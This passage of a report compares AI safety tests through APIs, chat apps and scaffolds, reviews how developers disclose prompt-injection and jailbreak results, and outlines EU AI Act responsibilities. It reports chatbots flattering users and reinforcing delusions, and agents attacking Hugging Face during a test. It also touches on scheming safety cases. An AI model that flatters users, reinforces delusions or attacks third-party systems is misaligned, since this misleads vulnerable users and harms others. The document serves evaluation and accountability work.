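*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much the safety of AI advice depends on the user's circumstances. An AI model rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, it rated the advice 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with little money, poor health and no support, it rated the same advice 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

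The researchers then added up to five personal details to the questions, including those that people said they would be most likely to mention. The advice still scored lower for vulnerable users than the ratings without context suggested. The study is exploratory, and an AI rater may exaggerate the effect. But the results support the view that the same controls can protect some people less than others, because the same answer is riskier for them.

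The argument from business needs explains why companies should have controls that individuals can't run. It doesn't explain why a simple control should reach individuals later, or why a student should lose crisis support because her chatbot comes from a smaller company. The argument from vulnerability, for its part, shows that consumers can be hurt more easily, but not that they are hurt more often than the people whose data businesses lose. With the evidence available in December 2026, the comparison looks like this:

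| Kind of harm | Better protected: consumer app or enterprise plan? | People using another company's chatbot | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that hurts other people | About equal on ordinary plans; vetted organisations get fewer filters | The provider's filters often still apply | Moderate for the filters; weak for actual harm |
| Attacks on AI agents | Enterprise, if an administrator restricts what agents can do | Depends on the developer, who may add no safeguards | Moderate for the controls; weak for actual losses |
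| Loss of private data | Enterprise, though it usually has more data to lose | Depends on the terms of both companies | Strong for the terms; weak for actual losses |
| Distress and self-harm | Consumer apps have more controls made for this, but probably more users at risk | Probably worst protected, apart from some specialised apps | Moderate for the quality of answers; weak for injuries |
| Harm to under-18s, including dependence on a companion | Consumer apps have most of the dedicated controls, but several failed in tests | Varies widely | Moderate that the controls have gaps; weak for their effect on harm |
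| Costs after something goes wrong | Enterprise, especially large customers that can negotiate | Usually have a contract only with the smaller company | Strong for the contract terms; weak for what people recover |

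## Do tests of a model show how the product behaves?

Most published safety tests use a model's API, because a program can send it thousands of prompts cheaply and with the same settings each time. Most people instead use a chat app, which has its own system prompt, filters and memory. Klem and Peters (2026) report in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily, found that 96% relied mainly on the API. If the app behaves differently, those studies' results don't describe the product most people use.

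Several research teams have sent the same prompts to a model directly and through its app. They usually found differences, but whether the app was safer depended on the model and the behaviour they measured.

### Users in distress

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudo-scientific theory. To test the app, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two of them graded every reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

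ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, and its bad behaviour was nearly twice as strong through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API, though the difference was smaller. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from the older model to the newer one. In the app, ChatGPT-5 still showed about a third as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-4o.

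The direction of these results is more reliable than the figure of 40. Each model had only 14 conversations on each surface, and the two graders agreed only moderately. A ratio that large also means referrals through the API were very rare, so a few more would have changed the ratio a lot. The grades also don't cover everything that matters. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then to have arrived at the hospital, apparently while still typing, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively.

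Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, used a single message instead of long conversations. In the message, the user says that someone pushed them down the stairs during a fight over borrowed perfume and that they hurt their head. In July 2026, the researchers sent the message to four chatbots, 30 times each as speech through the API, speech in the app, and text in the app. The table shows how many of the 30 replies told the user to get medical care, and how many asked whether the user was safe or badly hurt.

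| Chatbot | Medical care: API, speech | Medical care: app, speech | Medical care: app, text | Asked about safety: API, speech | Asked about safety: app, speech | Asked about safety: app, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

None of the 120 API replies asked about the user's safety. The apps often did, although Grok's text app never asked. The API replies mentioned medical care as often as the text apps did and more often than the voice apps. British guidance recommends seeking medical advice after a head injury if there is any concern, so this omission is important. Spoken replies were usually much shorter, but length doesn't fully explain the omission, because GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones and nine of the 30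 still didn't mention medical care.

The comparison between voice and text is stronger than the one between API and app, because the companies often supplied different models through the API and the app. Gemini's API replies came from 3.1 Flash-Lite and its app replies from 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 answered in both places, but Anthropic's API doesn't accept audio, so the researchers sent it a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. The study covers only one situation, but it does show that a company can't assume the results of typed tests of an app apply to people who speak to it.

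Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with and without claude.ai's system prompt. With the prompt, the share of appropriate responses in long simulated conversations rose from 69% to 90% for suicide and self-harm, and from 86% to 99% for child safety. On single harmful requests, harmless responses rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, so failures fell by about 60%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, but only from 0.09% to 0.47%.

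Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tended to give long answers to people in crisis and sometimes suggested less harmful substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute. It rewrote the system prompt to discourage both. In long conversations about elections, 91% of responses were appropriate both with and without the system prompt. This suggests that a system prompt helps most when it addresses a weakness the developer already knows about.

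Some of the improvement in the claude.ai scores may come from extended thinking, which was on in all of the claude.ai tests but only some of the API tests. Anthropic also ran both sets of tests without the real-time probes and later monitoring that it uses in production. The claude.ai scores therefore measure a model with a prompt, which is closer to the product but still lacks several of its controls.

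### Flattery and accuracy

Apps tend to flatter users more than the underlying models do. Klem and Peters took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 1,000 posts in which other users had blamed the writer, and another 1,000 quarrels told once from each side. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, asking each question three times in the app.

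With all the paper's measures of sycophancy combined, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had higher rates in the app than through the API. ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the API, Claude's was 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini's was 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek's rate was lower in the app, at 60.5%, than through the API, at 68.3%.

Some of this may be ordinary politeness, since the measures include softening criticism and sympathising with the writer. The clearest sign of flattery is telling both sides of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek did it for 82.3% of the quarrels through the API but 43% in the app, the largest difference in the study. The results hardly changed between the three rounds in the app, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. But each test was a single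 exchange, and flattery may develop differently over a long conversation.

An app can therefore be safer than the API in one respect and worse in another. Claude's system prompt appears to improve its answers about self-harm, but the Claude app flatters users more than the API does. Klem and Peters suspect that companies write instructions to make their apps warmer, and that warmth encourages agreement, but their study couldn't test this.

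Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Six measured general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. The researchers asked every question five times through the app and five times through the API. Each time, they started a new browser session with memory turned off and sent the question to both within seconds.

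All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Two attempts at the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9% of the time) than in the app (94.8%). Some gaps in scores were much larger than the average. On a test built from the same Reddit forum, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API, which supports Klem and Peters' finding about flattery.

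These gaps can change which model looks better. On the bias benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.3 through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A school that chose between them by API score would have picked the model that did worse in the app its students would use.

Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy, so the 3.4 points don't measure harm. A chatbot that gets slightly more logic puzzles wrong isn't necessarily more dangerous. The researchers tested ChatGPT through Enterprise accounts and Claude and Gemini through paid consumer accounts, so free users may get different results.

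### Why the scores differ

The system prompt could explain the difference between the app and the API, so Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the app, but it hardly affected accuracy. The average gap between app and API, regardless of which scored higher, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness of the answers or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

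The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the system prompt as a cause. Anthropic, which has the real prompt, found large effects on the behaviour it was trying to correct. The two results are compatible if a prompt mostly changes the behaviour it mentions. For example, an instruction about how to discuss self-harm is unlikely to affect scores on a reading comprehension test.

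The app and the API may also run different models under the same name, and companies don't generally reveal which exact version wrote an answer in the app. Kirgis and colleagues tested API versions that OpenAI's documentation described as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, yet results from the app and the API differed. Without confirmation that the weights are identical, nobody can attribute the whole difference to controls outside the model. The difference shows that an API test can be wrong about the product, but not how much of the product's safety lies outside the model.

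Behaviour can also change over time while the name stays the same. An earlier project tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same opening prompts, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which measured how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science, found that the gap between app and API can change too. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave one claim similar scores through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but most of the web scores were zero.

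### What a scaffold changes

Besides chat apps, developers build scaffolds around models, which are software that splits up a task or calls tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds affect safety scores. It tested six models from February 2026: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers.

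| Arrangement | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model receives the question and answers it | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy can revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

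ReAct and the critic changed the overall score by less than one percentage point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop seems to come from lost information. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but when the model split a question, the answer options rarely reached the calls that worked on the parts. Suppose a passage mentions an old man and a young man, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "cannot be determined" because the passage doesn't include that information. A call that never receives that option may pick one of the men, and the final step may then copy the mistake.

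Gringras tested this explanation by restoring the answer options in every call. On 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 through the original map-reduce scaffold and 186 with the options restored. DeepSeek's counts were 162, 101 and 141. Llama 4 gave 158 safe answers directly and 143 through the scaffold, with or without the options, so lost options can't be the whole explanation.

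So the 7.3 points partly measure a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. But a real product could lose information in the same way. If a user mentions an allergy at the start of a request and the scaffold passes only "suggest a dinner menu" to the model call that writes the menu, even a careful model can suggest a dish that is dangerous for that user.

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, so knowing which test an answer came from helps far more in predicting whether it was safe than knowing which scaffold produced it. The format of a test can also matter more than the scaffold. In a separate experiment, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% when they wrote their own, though the two formats also used different scoring methods.

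These results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than what surrounds the model. Without a scaffold, the five models tested on all four benchmarks gave safe answers between 67.0% and 85.2% of the time. Switching from Llama 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 could have raised the score by about 18 percentage points, whereas adding ReAct or a critic to Llama 4 would have changed it by less than four.

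The 0.5% figure can mislead, though, because it averages over effects that cancel out. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company using one of these models with map-reduce would learn almost nothing about its own result from the average. The percentages also depend on which scaffolds and benchmarks Gringras chose, and some of the 15.1% only reflects that certain tests are harder than others.

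A scaffold also differs from a safeguard in that it helps a model complete a task, whereas a safeguard, such as a filter or permission check, is meant to prevent something. None of Gringras's scaffolds could block a request or withhold a tool. No attacker was trying to get past them, and the model had no emails to send or files to delete. His results therefore don't conflict with the tests in which filters cut Fable's success at writing Firefox exploits by about 90%, or in which safeguards stopped most prompt injections in a browser.

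The critic came closest to a safeguard, because it was instructed to look for unsafe, biased or flattering answers. It raised the share of truthful answers by 4.1 points and the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. But on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the review pushed models towards answering "cannot be determined". The critic was also a copy of the model it reviewed and could only give advice.

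Gringras built simple versions of each scaffold, and commercial ones have more tools and instructions. He also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, to write much of the testing software. Excluding the model from the results reduced the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. He concludes that developers need to test each model in the configuration they plan to use.

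### The same answer for different users

Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer can be riskier for a vulnerable user, so even a test with the right app, model and settings can produce a wrong estimate of the risk.

The users in the study were clients invented by people with professional experience in healthcare or finance. Each profile covered 14 facts, such as income, debts and health, and the AI judge rated every answer with and without the profile. Advice to skip a meal now and then may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. For people with few vulnerabilities, financial advice sometimes scored higher once the judge had the profile. A test that leaves out the user's circumstances therefore tends to measure safety for an average person, and it is most misleading about the most vulnerable users.

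Adding personal facts to the questions solves only part of this problem. It raised the safety score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, still about a point below the score without a profile. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked about as well as adding those that users said they were most likely to mention, because the two lists largely overlapped.

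This is why Kempermann and colleagues want whoever grades the answers to know the user's circumstances, even if the chatbot doesn't. The proposal is sensible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because no human experts checked the judge's ratings. The study also used single questions, so it didn't cover what a chatbot might learn about someone over a long conversation or from its memory of earlier ones.

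The app studies leave out memory too. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues turned memory off. This makes the experiments cleaner, but a person who has confided in a chatbot for a year may get different answers. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 people complete personality questionnaires and then ask their usual chatbots to do the same. They report some correlation between the two sets of answers. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result is a reason to include accounts with a chat history in future tests.

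### A procedure for testing a product

These studies suggest how a company could test its own product. For example, the tutoring company from earlier wants to find out how the homework helper it built on the API responds to a student in crisis.

1. Write down exactly what the test covers. This includes the surface (the website or the phone app, typed or spoken), the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the type of account, the student's stated age, whether memory is on, and the date. "We tested Claude" isn't enough for anyone to repeat the test.
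2. Write realistic conversations for several kinds of student, including some who never mention their age or say directly what is wrong. Give the graders each student's full circumstances. Some conversations should be long, because the timing of a response matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the app, but the older model did so mostly near the start and the newer one mostly near the end.
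3. Run the conversations through the finished product, as a student would use it. Then run them again with the company's own safeguards turned off, and with each safeguard on by itself. Record whether the model, the system prompt or a filter was responsible for each good outcome, as far as the logs show it.
4. Run all the versions at the same time. Otherwise a change to the model can look like an effect of the safeguards, a problem that affected Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sending each question to the app and the API together.
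5. Repeat every conversation and report the number of attempts. If the helper responds well 30 times out of 30, its true failure rate could still be about 10%.
6. Include harmless conversations. A helper that shows a crisis message whenever a student mentions *Romeo and Juliet* would do very well on the other tests.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or filters, and also on a regular schedule, since the provider may change something without announcing it. Keep some conversations the same so that results are comparable, and add new ones so that nobody simply adjusts the product to pass.

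If the product can take actions, the company also needs to test it against an attacker who makes many attempts, because a prompt injection is more likely to succeed at least once when the attacker can keep trying.

The third step is the most informative but also the hardest for outsiders to carry out. The tutoring company can turn off its own filter but not the provider's, and it can't remove the model's training. Only Anthropic or OpenAI could run the full comparison. An independent researcher can usually compare the app with the API, which shows whether the two differ but not which control is responsible for any difference.

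Testing an app is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' services, and at that rate 10,000 questions would take more than eight days. Some companies' terms may also forbid automated testing of their apps. It is therefore still more practical to look for problems through the API, as long as testers check the important ones in the app. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies to offer an API version that behaves as much like the app as possible. That would make large tests of the real product much easier, but someone would still need to compare the two regularly, since OpenAI had already described its chat models on the API in almost those terms.

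## What must a safety claim say, and who can check it?

When Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in September 2026, it reported that the model, tested without a system prompt, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The Claude app's system prompt prevented about nine-tenths of those failures. A journalist who wrote that the newest Claude handled such requests worse than its predecessors would have described the model accurately but misled readers about the app.

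A true statement about a product can mislead about the model in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which could still produce working exploits, so the filters had made only the product safer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is clearer. It says the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards.

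A claim about a product may also leave out the developer's own use of the model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said that later testing indicated its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That may reassure ChatGPT's customers, but the agents were running inside OpenAI, evidently without those safeguards, so they did not protect Hugging Face.

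### What the four companies disclose

In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on four surfaces, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave one robustness score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors. Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number. Meta published a test of its guardrails but no system card for a closed model.

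OpenAI's score of 0.963 is high but below the 0.998 of an earlier model, GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. OpenAI did not present this as a decline. The change would have been much easier to notice if OpenAI had reported the rate of successful attacks instead.

OpenAI has since disclosed more in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The company dropped the connectors test because recent models score almost perfectly on it. It now uses Gray Swan's injection test and GPT-Red, an automated attacker that also helps train its models. It also reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks as an attacker makes more attempts. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to resist that attacker.

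OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak tests leave out its production filters and measure only one layer. That description is clear, but a customer can't learn from it what the filters add. OpenAI ran its tests for under-18s with the teen protections in place, so two scores in the same document can reflect different sets of protections.

Anthropic's use of the word "safeguards" can also confuse readers. Anthropic says in its Opus 5 system card that its tests include safeguards unless otherwise noted. It also describes the "helpful-only" version as having no safeguards, so the word covers refusal training as well as filters. Several important tests in the card, including Gray Swan's, ran without the added safeguards.

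The table compares the most detailed disclosures about attacks.

| | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Google, spring 2026 | Meta, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection tests | Coding, graphical interface, browser and tool use | Planted text, and users' attempts to override instructions | No published figures | Guardrails on a public benchmark |
| Outside controls | On and off for several surfaces | Off in jailbreak tests, on in tests for under-18s | No published figures | On and off |
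| Attempts | Up to 200 per scenario | Rising numbers for jailbreaks, an average for injection | No published figures | One overall rate |
| Attacker | People and adaptive software | Adaptive software | No published figures | Known attacks |

Both Anthropic and OpenAI published newer cards in November. Mowshowitz's review shows that Anthropic's again covers prompt injection.

More disclosure doesn't always make results easier to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares Anthropic's June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software and others on large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. The researchers found similar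 practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic revealed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors'.

They also criticised Anthropic for quietly reporting bad news, such as Mythos 5's weaker resistance to prompt injection, beneath a reassuring headline. This is a risk in long documents because most readers will see only the summary. The May card for Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages.

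### Rankings with unlike conditions

Anthropic's July chart of Gray Swan's results shows Opus 5 beating every rival. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while Anthropic accessed the other companies' models through public APIs, which may have had safeguards running.

If a rival's model followed 40% of planted instructions but a filter on its endpoint stopped half of them, the chart would show 20%, making the model look better than it is. Any distortion therefore probably favoured Anthropic's rivals.

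The chart gives a developer choosing between APIs a roughly fair comparison, because Claude's API comes without the injection safeguards that Anthropic adds to its own apps. It is less useful for choosing between apps, because it leaves out those safeguards and any that rivals add only in their own apps.

The conditions also differed because Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the contest that produced the attacks, so people had developed some of them against it. Anthropic warned that Gemini's result was not directly comparable with the rest.

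Such warnings easily get lost. A week after the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's paragraph of results on his blog but left out its explanation of the unequal safeguards (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection "in its own software", but in its headline it credited only the model, even though auto mode had been on.

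Safety scores are also hard to compare over time. In February, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. By May, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding was 7%. The rise may be due partly to the model, since Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, and partly to better attacks. OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores directly across its system cards, because its tests and grading methods change.

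### What a safety case adds

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a more demanding format, the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them.

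The tutoring company might claim that its homework helper refers students who mention self-harm to sources of help. Its evidence could be 500 test conversations. In its argument, the company would have to explain why those conversations resemble real ones and why the helper it tested is the same as the one students use. A critic could accept the test results but point out that nobody had tested the voice version.

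*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that developers typically make in safety cases: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it is unlikely to attempt harm, or that other measures prevent harm even if the model has the ability. Each argument needs different evidence. Anthropic can't argue that Fable 5 is unable to write exploits, because Mythos 5 has the same weights and writes them. Its case therefore has to depend largely on the filters, so it needs tests of them.

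Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that it was unable to scheme. The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* worked on it part-time for three months and never learned whether "AI model" included tools, memory and guardrails. The answer affects what the case covers. If the term meant only the language model, adding memory could give the system an ability that the tests had missed. If it included guardrails, DeepMind would have to make the case again after removing one.

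Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar format, setting out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims. One claim is about the models themselves, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated, which depends on the controls around the models. The report argues separately about Anthropic's own use and its customers' use. Critics can therefore dispute one step without rejecting the whole report, although Anthropic redacts parts of the public version.

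"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The scores involve judgment and cover only what companies had written down. A company's actual practice may be better, but outsiders can't hold it to a standard it hasn't stated.

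### Why claims expire

Fable 5 had at least four sets of safeguards in its first three months, all under the same name. Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, after the changes to the hidden limit and the cyber filter that Mowshowitz and Poireault described. A biologist who read a June test would have had a poor idea of what Fable 5 would answer in September.

The model can also change under the same name. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix on 22 September. On 7 October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a new safety report for an updated version. A developer who had tested either model in September would have needed to repeat the tests. Claims about data can expire without any change to the model. Anthropic's promise not to train on personal chats by default, for example, expired in 2025.

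Companies sometimes put an existing model into a new kind of product. The appendix OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of Astra's answers in a chat can't show what such an agent will do overnight. A claim can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly.

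OpenAI records these changes in a dated log at the top of the card, and other developers should do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without clear justification. Unless developers log each revision and explain it, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a lowered standard.

A safety claim may go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers improve. In coding, the stronger version of Shade broke through Opus 5's own defences far more often than the existing version did.

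Lee and colleagues also describe a problem for companies that build on somebody else's model. A safety case traditionally relies on engineers being able to freeze the system they tested, but the provider may update the model without notice. Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that the company updates after each round of design or testing, with a registry of verified versions for auditors. The tutoring company could start more simply by listing the changes that would invalidate its claim, such as a new model, prompt, filter or tool, and adding an expiry date in case the provider changes something without announcing it.

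### What outsiders can check

| Layer | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Its answers through the API | Which version answered, and what it would do without the provider's filters |
| System prompt | Published versions and the app's behaviour | Unpublished versions |
| Filters | Whether a particular request gets through | The exact rules, and any hidden reduction in quality |
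| Tool permissions | Whether a blocked action stays blocked on the customer's own account | Whether the rule has gaps nobody has tried |
| Logs | Whether a known action appears | Whether older records are complete |
| Retention and training | The written terms | Whether the provider follows them |
| Later review | Very little without breaking the provider's rules | How much misuse it catches |

Fixed controls are the easiest to check, since a customer can try a forbidden action and see whether it is blocked. Filters are harder to check. If a researcher had tested Fable 5's help with frontier AI work on launch day, the hidden limit would have looked like a weakness in the model. Outsiders knew about the limit because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

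The law sometimes prevents developers from testing a safeguard directly. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that generating sexual images of children is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Developers therefore test stand-in concepts or skip such tests. Police can legally generate the images for testing but may lack the money or expertise. The paper recommends that governments let vetted institutions do this testing under secure conditions.

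Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their filters secret. Kale and colleagues point out that people who make such images collaborate to get around safeguards. An attacker with a copy of a classifier could try thousands of phrasings on a private computer, where the provider has no account to close. Cryptographers can publish how a cipher works because its security depends on a secret key, which users can replace. A classifier has no such key, and repairing it may require retraining.

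This argument justifies withholding a classifier's weights, thresholds and training examples. It is a much weaker reason to withhold whether the filter was on during a test, how many attempts the attacker had, or when the company last changed the filter. An attacker gains little from these details, and Anthropic already publishes much of this information about prompt injection.

Government institutes and hired testers can examine the more sensitive details in confidence, but the public then has to trust that the testers are independent and that the company lets them publish unfavorable results. Business customers can also run some checks themselves. VentureBeat advises them to treat a surface as untested if the vendor has published no attack rate for it, to get written confirmation of which rate applies to their own setup, and to run their own attacks before launch.

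### Rewriting "safe for general use"

"This model is safe for general use" doesn't identify a harm, a product or a test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also contains results for Fable 5, which make a more precise claim possible for one kind of misuse:

Anthropic reported on 24 July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately in 91% of 120 simulated conversations, give or take 5 percentage points. In each conversation, a user pushed step by step for help with election abuses, such as cloning an official's voice. The tests used the default system prompt that ordinary accounts get in the Claude.ai app, but not the real-time filters or later monitoring that Anthropic also uses.

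The new version is less reassuring because it shows that about one conversation in eleven went wrong. Readers can decide whether that is safe enough, and they can see that the full product might do better. Naming the surface makes little difference here, since Fable 5 scored 88% through the API without a system prompt. It would matter much more for self-harm, where the app's system prompt greatly improved Opus 5's answers.

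Anthropic's launch announcement focused more on hacking, which needs a separate claim. That claim could cite the 5% of short hacking tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete before the June launch. A customer would still need to know which surface and account type that figure covered, because vetted organisations get fewer filters. The claim also needed a new test after 1 July, when Anthropic changed the cyber filter.

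Few companies would put all this on a product page, but they could advertise a short version, such as "with its default filters, Fable 5 resisted most hacking attempts in our June 2026 tests", and link to the full claim.

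## Who is legally responsible for each layer?

A regulator can act against a company whose safety claim misleads customers, but responsibility for the safeguards themselves is spread across several sets of rules. The European Union has separate rules for models, products built on them, defects that injure people, and personal data. The United States relies on state laws and general consumer protection law, and for a few weeks in June 2026 it also relied on an export order.

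### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, separates the model from the product much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

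Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The legal duties for an AI system depend on what the system is for. A tool that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit is "high-risk", so its provider needs risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is to tell people they are talking to an AI.

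Under the Act, a bank that develops an assistant on Claude's API and offers it under the bank's name is usually both the provider and the deployer of that system. Anthropic is the provider of the model.

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The law firm Cooley (2026) says that chatbot disclosure and the European Commission's enforcement powers kept their original date.

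| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure; the Commission's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 |
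| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market when its deadline arrives generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long, because AI products change often. Swapping in a new model under the same product name should probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a new filter or system prompt would.

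### A ban that depends on safeguards

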